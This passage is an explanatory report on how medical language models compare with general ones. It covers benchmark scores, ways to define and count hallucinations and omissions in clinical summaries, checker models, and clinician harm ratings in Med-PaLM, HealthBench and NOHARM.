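| EHRQA (patient records) | 70.9% | 67.6% | −3.3 | None listed |
| MR-Bench (patient records) | 37.1% | 26.9% | −10.2 | None listed |

MedGemma was trained on many questions in the same style as those in the first three tests. Where it had no such training, its score rose by less than three points.

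The gain on MedXpertQA may also be small because the test is too hard for a 4B model. Its text questions have ten options, so guessing scores 10%, and neither model did much better than that. MMLU is a more useful comparison because both models answered most of its questions correctly and still had room to improve, but the gain there was just as small.

The drop on EHRQA might not worry a developer by itself, since that test covers only 19 simulated patients, but the larger drop on MR-Bench, which uses real records, makes the EHRQA result more credible. Google's statement that MedGemma outperforms Gemma on every text-only health benchmark it tested is true only because the model card lists EHRQA under a separate heading. A hospital choosing a 4B model to read records would probably pick the worse one if it relied on MedQA scores.

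These results do not apply to MedGemma 2, which has a new base model. A developer can compare MedGemma 2 with Gemma 4 in the same way, preferably on the hospital's own documents.

### Why the studies disagree

The same medical model can look better or worse than its general counterpart depending on the study.

| Medical model | Study in which it did better | Study in which it did worse |
|---|---|---|
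| BioMistral 7B | Jeong and colleagues: won 46% of comparisons and lost none, with three examples | Dorfner and colleagues: 37.2% against 46.4% on NEJM cases |
| UltraMedical 8B | Ren and colleagues: 40.9% against 28.5% on MR-Bench | Keng and Sun: 53.1% against 58.8% on spotting jargon |
| MedGemma 4B | Warner and colleagues: win rate of 0.378 against 0.321 | Ren and colleagues: 26.9% against 37.1% on MR-Bench |

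The conflicting results for BioMistral probably come from different baselines. Its developers started from the first release of Mistral 7B's instruction-tuned version, and Jeong and colleagues compared it with that same release. Dorfner and colleagues used the second release, which had improvements unrelated to medicine that BioMistral lacked. Their comparison is fair for someone choosing a model, but it is not a fair test of BioMistral's training.

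The gain from medical tuning also depends on the strength of the base model. On MR-Bench, the HuatuoGPT-o1 medical tuning method raised Llama 3.1 8B from 28.5% to 37.3%, but Qwen2.5 7B only from 40.4% to 41.0%. All nine medical models built on Llama models scored higher on MR-Bench than their base models, while three of the other four scored lower. A developer who tunes a weak model can therefore report a large gain even if the result is still worse than a stronger untuned model.

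Some medical models have also been trained to reason at length before answering, unlike their base models. Warner and colleagues point out that Baichuan-M2 differs from its base model, Qwen2.5 32B, in this way. In their tests, general models usually improved after reasoning training, so some of Baichuan-M2's lead may come from that training rather than from medical data. A fairer comparison would give the base model the same amount of reasoning training on non-medical problems. Doll and colleagues used a similar control when they trained a model on random German web pages.

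The type of medical training has changed too. Most of the models in the first study by Jeong and colleagues were trained by continued pre-training. Newer models are trained on a stronger model's answers or with rewards, often using exam questions, which may be why they do so much better on exams in particular.

### Other reasons to specialise

A hospital that runs a medical model on its own computers gains privacy and offline use, but it would gain the same benefits from a downloadable general model. These benefits are a reason to choose a medical model only if it is the best model that the hospital's hardware can run.

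Fine-tuning is more likely to be worthwhile when the hardware is modest. In *Tug of Watts*, Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 13 small general models on medical questions using a single graphics processor. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 67.1% to 76.9%, slightly above the 74.7% of an untuned model with 14 billion weights. The tuned model also used about a sixth less energy than the larger one to answer the questions (0.064 kilowatt-hours against 0.077), not counting the energy for fine-tuning. The benefit varied widely, and Llama 3.1 8B gained only one point. Part of the improvement probably comes from practice with exam questions, so a hospital should fine-tune on examples of the work it wants done.

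Running a model locally can cost more than using a commercial one. Warner and colleagues estimated costs at $2 per processor-hour and found that GLM 4.7, the best downloadable model on their automatically marked tests, cost more per question than the cheapest commercial models. Medical training can reduce the cost if the model learns to reason more briefly. Baichuan-M3 was noticeably cheaper to run than Qwen3 235B, which wrote far more before answering.

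Language can be a good reason to specialise, as the German studies showed, provided that the medical training is in the language in which the model will be used. Most medical training data is in English, however, and training on it may worsen performance in other languages. On JMED, a Chinese test, nine of the 13 medical models that Ren and colleagues tested scored below their base models.

The case for specialising is stronger for medical images. In grading retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, Gemma 3 4B scored 14.4% and MedGemma 4B scored 64.9%. Gemma 3 27B, a much larger general model, scored 20.3%, so its size did not make up for the lack of specialised training. On questions about pathology slides, Gemma 3 4B scored 37.1%, MedGemma 4B 69.8% and Gemma 3 27B 42.2%. Both are Google's own tests, and neither comparison includes the strongest general models.

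Adding medical images to the training data does not guarantee such gains. Jeong and colleagues tested two earlier medical image models, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo, and found them almost indistinguishable from their base models. MedGemma's retrained image encoder may explain its better results.

Specialised models such as NYU Langone's Lang1 also predict patient outcomes well, because hospitals can train them on past records with known outcomes that general models were never trained on. A hospital with thousands of labelled cases and a narrow prediction task has a better reason to build its own model than a hospital that wants a medical chatbot.

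## Measuring hallucination

Exam scores measure how often a model chooses the right answer, but a hospital that uses a model to write summaries or advice also needs to know how often it makes things up. Published hallucination rates are hard to use on their own. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies with rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates vary partly because the models and tasks differed, and partly because the researchers counted different things.

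### Deciding what to count

Evaluators have to define hallucination before they can count it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, at first defined a medical hallucination as any instance of misleading medical content, which leaves much open to dispute. In one example, the record of a woman with chest pain states that she reports no edema (swelling caused by fluid), but the model's summary says she reports no leg swelling. The paper marks this as a hallucination because edema can occur anywhere in the body. Many doctors would accept the summary, since they usually look for edema in a heart patient's legs. The current version of the paper counts an error only if it could alter a clinical decision, which would exclude most cases like this one.

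The evaluator also needs a reference to check the output against. These examples, adapted from the same paper, show which errors the evaluator can and cannot detect with each reference.

| Reference | An error it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | Tetracycline for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease | Invented facts about the patient |
| The patient's record | Amoxicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy | Mistakes already in the record |
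| A cited source | "90% efficacy" from a trial that never took place | Genuine sources that are out of date |

Amoxicillin is a standard antibiotic, so a reviewer who checked only against a textbook could approve the prescription in the second row.

The hallucination rate depends most on the unit counted. Suppose 100 summaries each have 30 sentences of two claims each, and clinicians find 45 false claims in 40 different sentences across 30 summaries. The hallucination rate is then 0.75% of claims, 1.3% of sentences or 30% of summaries. All three are correct, but the last matters most to a doctor about to read one summary. Reviewers have to count omissions separately, starting from the source, because a missing fact can't be labelled in the summary.

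Clinicians then label the output, preferably two of them working separately and without knowing which model wrote it. This is slow, so researchers often use a language model for part of the labelling. For *Med-HEAL* (2026), a collection of mistakes BioMistral made when answering questions about patients' records, GPT-4o sorted the errors into categories. An automatic labeller also makes mistakes, so clinicians should check samples of both the output it passed and the output it flagged.

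The labellers also grade how serious each error is, because an invented allergy matters more than a wrong date for an old X-ray. Kim and colleagues used a scale from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic).

### Do medical models hallucinate more than general ones?

Kim and colleagues compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks from Med-HALT, a 2023 benchmark. Three of the tasks test reasoning:

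- The model is shown a randomly suggested answer to a medical question and has to judge whether it is right.
- It has to recognise when none of the listed options is correct.
- It has to notice that a question is nonsense.

The other four test recall of PubMed, for example by giving the model an abstract and asking for the article's web address, or by giving it an article's number and asking for the title.

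The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. MedGemma's share ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. Asking the models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. With this prompting, the share for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best performers, rose from 87.6% to more than 97%.

On these tasks, a hallucination mostly means a wrong answer. In the first version of the paper, a right answer earned 1 point and any other answer lost a quarter of a point, so the average score was

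*S* = *p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = 1.25*p* − 0.25,

where *p* is the share of right answers. This is just accuracy on a different scale. A model that admitted it did not know an article's address lost as much as one that invented an address, although only the second would mislead anyone. The recall tasks also favour models that have memorised more, since nothing in an abstract helps a model to work out an arbitrary number.

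Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, and the rest to gaps in knowledge. In an earlier exercise, seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise checked what five general models wrote about 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 24.6% when putting events in order and 18.7% when interpreting laboratory results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 had rates of 0.5% or lower on both tasks. These rates are rough, because the paper gives two different figures for one Gemini model's diagnoses and reports a discrepancy in the data.

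The annotators also found omissions, which a count of false statements would not include. For one patient with cancer, the model's account of the laboratory results left out a very high lactate level, which can mean the tissues are not getting enough oxygen.

Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from the reasoning ability and broad knowledge that models gain in large-scale pre-training, rather than from narrow medical tuning. Their results are a good reason to choose a strong general model over these four medical ones, but they are poor evidence about the effect of medical tuning, because the two groups differ in many other ways. The medical models in the first version were PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlpaCare-13B, all built on early Llama models. The general models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and were mostly newer. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, about 50 times as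 many as either 13B model. None of the medical models was built on one of the general models tested. The 51.3% figure also depends heavily on two models, because the median of four results is the average of the middle two.

A fair test of how medical training affects hallucination would run MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B on the same tasks. The closest comparison is in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of reports on thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from an artery in the brain. It includes BioMistral 7B and the general Mistral 7B, each fine-tuned on the task. The study measured hallucination rates for four models, and all were between 23% and 25%, so BioMistral's extra medical training seems to have made little difference. The most common hallucination, at 45% of the total, was naming the wrong side of the body for a blood vessel. Another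 31% concerned which vessel the doctors had reopened.

### Hallucinations and omissions in clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted errors in clinical notes written by a language model. Most of them worked at Tortus AI, a London company that makes note-writing software for doctors. The model wrote the notes from transcripts of consultations, using 18 combinations of prompts and settings. Clinicians checked every sentence of the notes against the transcripts and looked for relevant information that the notes had left out. They called an error major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

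| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Fixing only the hallucinations would therefore leave most of the major errors in place. The software company Respan notes that the hallucinations were worst in the plan, the part of the note that sets out the next steps. An invented instruction there could lead directly to a wrong prescription or a test that nobody ordered.

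A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but it applies to each sentence. If errors occur independently, the chance that a note of 30 sentences contains at least one hallucination is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Major hallucinations occurred in 84 of 12,999 sentences, or about 0.65%. At that rate, about 18% of notes would contain a major hallucination. Roughly one note in three would contain a hallucination of any kind.

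The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, since a poor recording or a confusing patient history can cause several errors in the same note. With 30 sentences per note and a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence, the average note has 30 × 0.0147 ≈ 0.44 hallucinated sentences, whether or not they cluster. But the share of notes containing any would be only about 15% if hallucinated sentences always came in groups of three, and 44% if no note had more than one. Researchers who have labelled whole notes can count the affected ones, and they should publish that figure alongside the rate per sentence.

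Asgari and colleagues changed the prompts and the steps of the procedure, which reduced major errors below the rates earlier studies had reported for notes written by people. The rates in the table average over all 18 configurations, good and bad, so they do not predict how a particular product will perform. The comparison with people is indirect because those earlier studies used their own definitions of an error.

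*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared doctors' and models' summaries of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. The 22 senior physicians who reviewed the summaries did not know whether a doctor or a model had written them. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones*, the models made more errors overall, especially omissions and inaccuracies, but the doctors' summaries contained just as many hallucinations. Some of the doctors' apparent hallucinations may have been true, because a doctor who had treated the patient could include something that nobody had yet written in the notes, and a reviewer with only the notes would mark it as unsupported.

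### A hospital tool for summarising records

In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a preprint on the use of Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' records, at a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives its main results. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters. The researchers built an automatic detector that splits each summary into single claims and checks them for hallucinations.

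| Stage | Summaries | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the detector | 30 | 2,012 | — |
| Comparing it with physicians | 5 | 295 | 96.95% agreement |
| Running it on the rest | 671 | 40,452 | 11.79% of claims flagged |

That is about 60 claims per summary, seven of them flagged. Yesil Science concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts, which is more than the study can establish. The agreement figure is less impressive than it looks, because if 12% of claims are false, a detector that never flagged anything would agree with physicians 88% of the time. This detector disagreed with them on nine of 295 claims, or 3%. If all nine were false alarms, the true rate would be nearer 9% than 12%, which is still about five false claims in a typical summary. If all nine were missed hallucinations, the rate would be nearer 15%. Five summaries are also too few to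 show how well the detector works for unusual patients.

The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Ignoring most of the record could easily make it miss something important, and the flagged share of claims doesn't measure omissions. However, hospital notes repeat one another, so a good summary may need only a few of them. When the tool summarized the same case twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

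In the study's survey, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. Yesil Science presents this as evidence of distrust, but the figure seems alarmingly high given the rate of flagged claims.

### Planting a false detail

A model may also accept a falsehood in the question. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested this with 300 short patient descriptions, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test, physical sign or disease that does not exist. HealthDay lists "black blood cells" and "renal stormblood rebound echo" among the invented terms. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

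Six models went along with a false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the average from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely next token, did not significantly reduce the rate. This suggests that the errors do not come from random choices, since going along with the false detail was often the model's most likely response.

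Every question in this test contained a deliberate error, so 66% is not an estimate of how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use. Similar errors do occur in hospitals, however, when a doctor misspells a drug or copies a mistake from an old note, or when another AI system introduces one. Kim and colleagues give the example of a speech-recognition program that added "hyperactivated antibiotics" to a patient's words. A model summarising that transcript would have an error in its input, as the models in the study did.

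Evaluators who repeat the experiment should include real but rare terms as a control. A model that has been warned about false details might do well on the invented terms by rejecting every unfamiliar term, including the names of real diseases.

In a conversation, one invented detail can affect everything that follows. Suppose a patient never mentions their temperature, but the model writes that they have a fever of 38.5°C. Three questions later, it may use the fever as a reason to diagnose an infection. *MedBench v5* (2026) separately measures whether the model invents a value when information is missing, whether it repeats or builds on the invention in later turns, and whether it uses the invention to support its diagnosis. The benchmark also introduces contradictions to test whether the model corrects itself or makes up an explanation. A test that scores each reply on its own would count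 the later replies as new errors, or miss them because they follow logically from the first.

### Rates published in 2026

Several studies from 2026 give newer figures. The news site NeuronFeed covers a July preprint on summaries of clinical trials. The models in that study include Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much older GPT-4o. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* concerns treatment decisions after a stroke. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tests a system that answers questions from European heart guidelines and corrects its own drafts. *Do No Harm?* (2026) examines a sample of 1,500 custom medical chatbots that people have put online.

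| Source | Task | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesil Science | Summarising hospital records | 11.79% | Claims flagged by a detector |
| NeuronFeed | Summarising clinical trials | 45% | Summaries with a hallucination |
| *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework* | Advising on stroke treatment | 33.6% | Average for models working alone |
| *Mitigating Hallucinations* | Answering from heart guidelines | 1.7% | Answers still wrong after correction |
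| *Do No Harm?* | Custom medical chatbots | 25–30% | Chatbots with low factual accuracy |

The rates in the third column can't be used to rank these systems, because they have different units and the tasks differ in difficulty. The table does show that hallucination was not limited to the 2023 models. It gives no rate for MedGemma 2, so a hospital that wants to use that model will have to measure the rate itself.

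Many researchers still do not measure hallucination. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, found that only two had measured it. In one of them, GPT-4 invented 3 scores on a standard memory test and Llama 2 invented 27. An invented score could lead a doctor to misjudge how advanced a patient's dementia is.

### Retrieval with citations

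A model that has the relevant document in its prompt depends less on what it learned in training. If it also links each statement to a source, a doctor can check the statement in seconds. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes such a system for patients with heart failure. The model extracts answers to a fixed list of questions about the disease from the patient's record, then writes a summary with links to the original documents. In a small trial, physicians who relied on the summaries tended to review records faster and were no less accurate.

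The fixed list also protects against omissions, but only of items on the list, so a summary built around heart failure could leave out a suspicious lump. Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong passage or the model doesn't use the right one. Kim and colleagues found in their first version that retrieval was less effective when a model had trouble reconciling the retrieved text with what it had learned in training. Wind and colleagues found with multi-step searches in their radiology study that more searching is not always safer.

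### Reasoning and abstention

Step-by-step reasoning has the broadest support in benchmark results, having helped Kim and colleagues' models in 86.4% of comparisons. It is also easy to try, but it cannot supply a fact that is missing from both the record and the model's training. The physicians' audit suggests that most of the remaining errors are errors of reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* found that at least one medical model became less accurate when asked to reason.

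A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. If it declines the 200 about which it is least confident, and 60 of the wrong answers are among them, 40 errors remain in 800 answers, and the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. The model also withholds 140 correct answers. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, declining 200 questions removes only about 20 errors, and the rate stays at 10%. The benefit of abstention therefore depends on the model's calibration, which is often poor in medical models.

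When a model abstains in a summary, it can also turn a hallucination into an omission. The thrombectomy study suggests giving every statement a confidence score and suppressing those with low scores. If the model is unsure which artery the surgeons reopened, it would be safer to leave a visible gap for the doctor to fill than to remove the sentence without notice.

### A second model as checker

The most detailed evidence on automatic checking comes from the cardiology study, in which one model drafts an answer and a second compares each claim with five short passages from the guidelines. If the second model flags a claim, the system revises the answer. An audit found 284 hallucinations in the first drafts and 32 final answers that still contained a genuine error. Comparing these numbers may overstate the improvement, because one draft can contain several hallucinations.

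Only 44.7% to 50.6% of the claims the checker rejected were real hallucinations, and two checkers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.505). False alarms waste computation and could lead the system to remove or weaken correct advice. Checking is difficult partly because a guideline may recommend a drug for one group of patients and warn against it for another, and five short passages may not include the sentence that specifies the group.

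The checker also let some errors through. Experts reviewed a sample of the claims it had accepted and judged 95% of them correct. If an answer contains ten claims, the other 5% would average one doubtful claim in every two answers. That is hard to reconcile with an error rate of 1.7% unless the experts applied a stricter standard than the audit did. A hospital would want to know which standard is closer to its own before relying on either figure.

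Other tests confirm that language models have trouble spotting hallucinations. For *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues assembled 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, with false answers generated for the test. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the medically tuned UltraMedical all struggled to tell true answers from false ones. The best F1 score was only 0.625 on the hardest cases, where the false answers were closest in meaning to the true ones. A busy doctor is also most likely to miss these. Giving the models relevant background knowledge and letting them answer "not sure" improved scores by up to 38%.

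Generated errors may differ from the ones a model makes naturally, so developers should also test a checker on real mistakes, such as those in *Med-HEAL*. Where possible, they should choose a checker from a different model family, because two models with similar training can learn the same false information, and the checker will then miss the error.

Dividing the work among several models has a similar effect. In the stroke study, cooperating models had a hallucination rate of 20.6%, compared with 33.6% for models working alone, and an omission rate of 24.5%, compared with 38.5%. The drop in both rates is encouraging, since a system can easily reduce one by increasing the other. Rates above 20% are still far too high for emergency treatment without a doctor's review.

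Doctors' review of AI drafts can also fail. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot in which a tool drafted summaries for 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors changed less in the AI's drafts than in those written by physicians, but the senior doctors who read the edited summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI's. The hospital's researchers were concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust polished text and overlook its mistakes. Fewer edits therefore don't necessarily mean a better draft. A hospital can test its reviewers by giving them practice summaries with known errors and counting how many they catch.

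## Having clinicians judge harm

A wrong date in a summary may do no harm, while a missing warning about warfarin may kill a patient, so counting false statements is not enough to measure the danger. To estimate it, researchers ask clinicians what would probably happen to a patient if somebody followed the model's answer. Clinicians often disagree, and this problem also affects grading by language models, which now do much of it.

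### Med-PaLM's rating form

Google introduced the best-known rating form with Med-PaLM. Singhal and colleagues selected 140 questions, 100 of them web searches, from the same three collections as Med-PaLM's training examples, but none of the questions were among those examples. Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians all answered the questions. Nine other clinicians, from the United States, Britain and India, then rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them, with one clinician rating each answer.

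The form has twelve questions. Six cover signs of correct or incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning. The others cover agreement with the scientific consensus, content that should not be there, missing content, bias, and the extent and likelihood of harm. To rate the extent of harm, raters assumed that a patient or doctor would act on the answer, and chose between death, severe or life-threatening injury, moderate harm, mild harm and no harm. Only harm to physical or mental health counted. Before the main study, three clinicians rated trial answers and the team revised the instructions until the clinicians' approaches converged, according to the preprint by Singhal and colleagues.

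| Judgment | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Leaves out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Contains information that is wrong for some group of patients | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Helpful (rated by five people without medical training) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

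Med-PaLM's answers contained incorrect content slightly more often than Flan-PaLM's, but the raters judged far fewer of them harmful. The main improvement was that Med-PaLM left out less information. Of the clinicians' own answers, 1.4% contained incorrect content but 5.7% could lead to harm, so most of the harmful ones must have had some other fault, probably missing information. Singhal and colleagues suggest that tuning made Med-PaLM's answers more detailed, which leaves fewer gaps but gives the model more chances to be wrong.

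The near tie between Med-PaLM and the clinicians on harm is weak evidence that they were equally safe. With 140 answers, a rate of 5.9% has a margin of error of about four points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of several points. A second rater might also have classified many of the answers differently. The severity scale comes from a system for reporting incidents in hospitals. Doctors there vary substantially in how they rate harm, even though they know what happened to the patient. Singhal and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective estimates.

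### Side-by-side ratings for Med-PaLM 2

When Google repeated the exercise with Med-PaLM 2, the 140 questions were too few to distinguish the new model from either Med-PaLM or the physicians. Singhal and colleagues therefore expanded the set to 1,066 questions and showed raters two answers at a time. For each of nine qualities, the rater chose the better answer or declared a tie. Comparing answers is more sensitive because a rater who would score both "no harm" may still see that one is safer.

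Physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to other physicians' answers on eight of the nine qualities. In 72.9% of comparisons, for example, they judged that the model's answer better reflected the medical consensus. They preferred the physician-written answers only for avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant information.

Length may explain part of the model's lead. On the 140 original questions, Med-PaLM 2's median answer was 794 characters long, while the physicians' was about 338. Longer answers tend to omit less. The physicians were also writing for an imagined member of the public, not a particular patient. Preferring one answer to another also doesn't show whether either is safe enough to use.

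In a blind side-by-side comparison by Google DeepMind on 98 primary care queries, doctors preferred its "AI co-clinician" to GPT-5.4 with web search by 63 to 30, The Decoder reported in 2026. A separate check found a critical error in one of the 98 cases. With so few cases, the true rate of critical errors could be above 5%.

Google also wrote adversarial questions for Med-PaLM 2, designed to draw out harmful or biased answers. One set covers subjects such as suicide, drug use, obesity and medical misinformation. The other focuses on health equity, including access to care and living conditions, and its questions often ask for advice only indirectly. Physicians rated the risk of harm as low for 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 79.4% of Med-PaLM's. The comparison did not include physicians' answers, so it does not show whether doctors would have done better.

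The most realistic test used the 20 questions from Stanford's consultation service, which Med-PaLM 2 answered using web search. The table gives the number of answers, out of 20, that raters considered harmless.

| Raters | Med-PaLM 2 | Generalists' answers | Specialists' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists (at least 80% agreeing) | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Specialists (one per answer) | 17 | 19 | 18 |

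The generalists flagged more answers from specialists than from the model or other generalists. They may have caught real mistakes or misjudged advice outside their own field. The difference was only one or two answers, which is too small to rank the three sources.

Google's researchers designed both models, the form and the studies, so independent replication matters. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, assessed similar qualities and also found that models did well. For limiting the extent of harm, where a higher score is safer, raters gave clinicians' answers an average of 3.16 and all the models more than 4.25. Like Google's studies, it rated written answers, and in both of Google's studies each question got a single reply. If someone asks whether a symptom is serious, the safest reply may be a question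 about their medical history, which would earn little credit on a form designed for complete answers.

### HealthBench: points for and against

Clinicians cannot rate every answer from every new model. For OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, physicians wrote the marking criteria once, and a language model applies them. According to *ClinConsensus (2026)*, which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Models generated most of the conversations.

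As in Baichuan's reward rubrics, each criterion has positive or negative points, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action (2025)*. The grader is GPT-4.1. The score for a conversation is

score = (sum of the points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points).

Negative points reduce the numerator but not the denominator, so a perfect reply scores 1 and an empty one usually scores 0.

Consider again the woman on warfarin who asks how much ibuprofen she can take for back pain. Suppose the model writes a long, friendly reply with sound advice about backs, and adds that ibuprofen is fine to take with warfarin. An invented rubric might score it like this:

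| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | +10 | No |
| Says that the combination is safe | −10 | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care, such as numbness | +7 | Yes |
| Suggests heat and gentle movement | +6 | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor if the pain continues | +6 | Yes |
| Asks how the pain began | +5 | Yes |
| Gives the usual daily limit for ibuprofen | +4 | Yes |
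| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes |

The reply gets 32 of the 42 available points for its merits and loses 10 for the dangerous sentence, so it scores 22/42, or 52%. A two-sentence reply that warned her about the bleeding in plain language and told her not to take ibuprofen would score only 14/42, or 33%, even though the first reply could kill her.

A minimum score would not reliably prevent this. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of its 30 criteria, but the dangerous reply above meets most of the desirable ones. *InclusionMed (2026)*, a project that selects and reruns medical benchmarks, describes a stricter rule used in PhysicianBench. A model works through 100 cases in a simulated records system and passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint, so a trivial mistake fails a case just as a fatal one does. The simplest remedy for HealthBench users is to publish,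 next to the average score, the share of replies that met any of the most heavily penalised criteria.

### Do model graders agree with physicians?

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading against 60,896 grades from physicians. The usual measure of agreement is macro-F1, which *Does the Citation Matter? (2026)* defines as the unweighted average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". Averaging the two keeps a grader from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would have an F1 score of 0.87 on "met" and 0 on "not met", for a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

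GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) notes that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Much of the physicians' agreement could arise by chance, so this is a modest standard. Pairs of physicians gave the same grade about 78% of the time, but two people who each marked 77% of criteria as met at random would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Correcting for chance gives a kappa of about 0.38.

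About 82% of the variation in grades was specific to the case and only 2.4% came from which physician did the grading, so strict or lenient physicians were not the main cause. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good replies but split over mediocre ones. They disagreed on 25.8% of cases about referring a patient to emergency care, which is worrying because a mistake there can be fatal.

The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test writers can therefore reduce disagreement a little by supplying missing facts, such as the patient's age, but most of it would remain.

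The check also covers only some of the criteria the grader applies. Physicians graded 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, which used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI search summaries, 15% of the criteria were general and the rest were specific to one conversation. Agreement could be better on the specific criteria, because it is easier to decide whether a reply mentions bleeding than whether it hedges appropriately, but OpenAI's check did not measure this.

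### Later versions and current scores

By late 2026, HealthBench no longer separated strong models well. *InclusionMed* ran eight models on it and dropped it for that reason, but kept HealthBench Professional, a 2026 version with 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. The new version adjusts scores for reply length, which reduces the reward for writing more. It still scores only the next reply in a conversation.

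Baichuan-M3, a medical model, beat GPT-5.2 on HealthBench's hard questions, but stronger general models have appeared since. In November 2026, *InclusionMed* ranked 22 models by their average score on five benchmarks, including HealthBench Professional. Gemini 4 Argon led with 49.1 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 48.9 each. GPT-6 Astra scored 45.1. These averages include administrative work and research computing, so they are not safety scores.

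The detailed results are more relevant to harm than the average scores. On HealthBench Professional, all ten top-ranked models scored higher on communicating with patients than on making clinical decisions. They also tended to do worse at planning treatment than at assessment and diagnosis. A hospital that wants help with treatment decisions should look at the scores for those decisions separately, since good communication with patients can raise a model's average.

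### NOHARM: counting harmful actions and omissions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, listed things a doctor might do for a patient and asked specialists how harmful each would be. Their benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, based on real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. The team changed details such as exact ages and test results so that nobody could identify the patients.

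They built the marking scheme in four steps:

1. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case, 17,278 in all.
2. Physicians merged duplicates and checked the rest, which left 4,249 actions.
3. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and 1 means that carrying it out could.
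4. An action counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Otherwise the team lowered it by one level.

A model writes its plan freely, without seeing the list. A grader made of two Gemini models matches the plan to the listed actions. Recommending an action rated 1 to 3 counts as a harmful action, and failing to recommend one rated 7 to 9 counts as a harmful omission. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean the benefit is uncertain.

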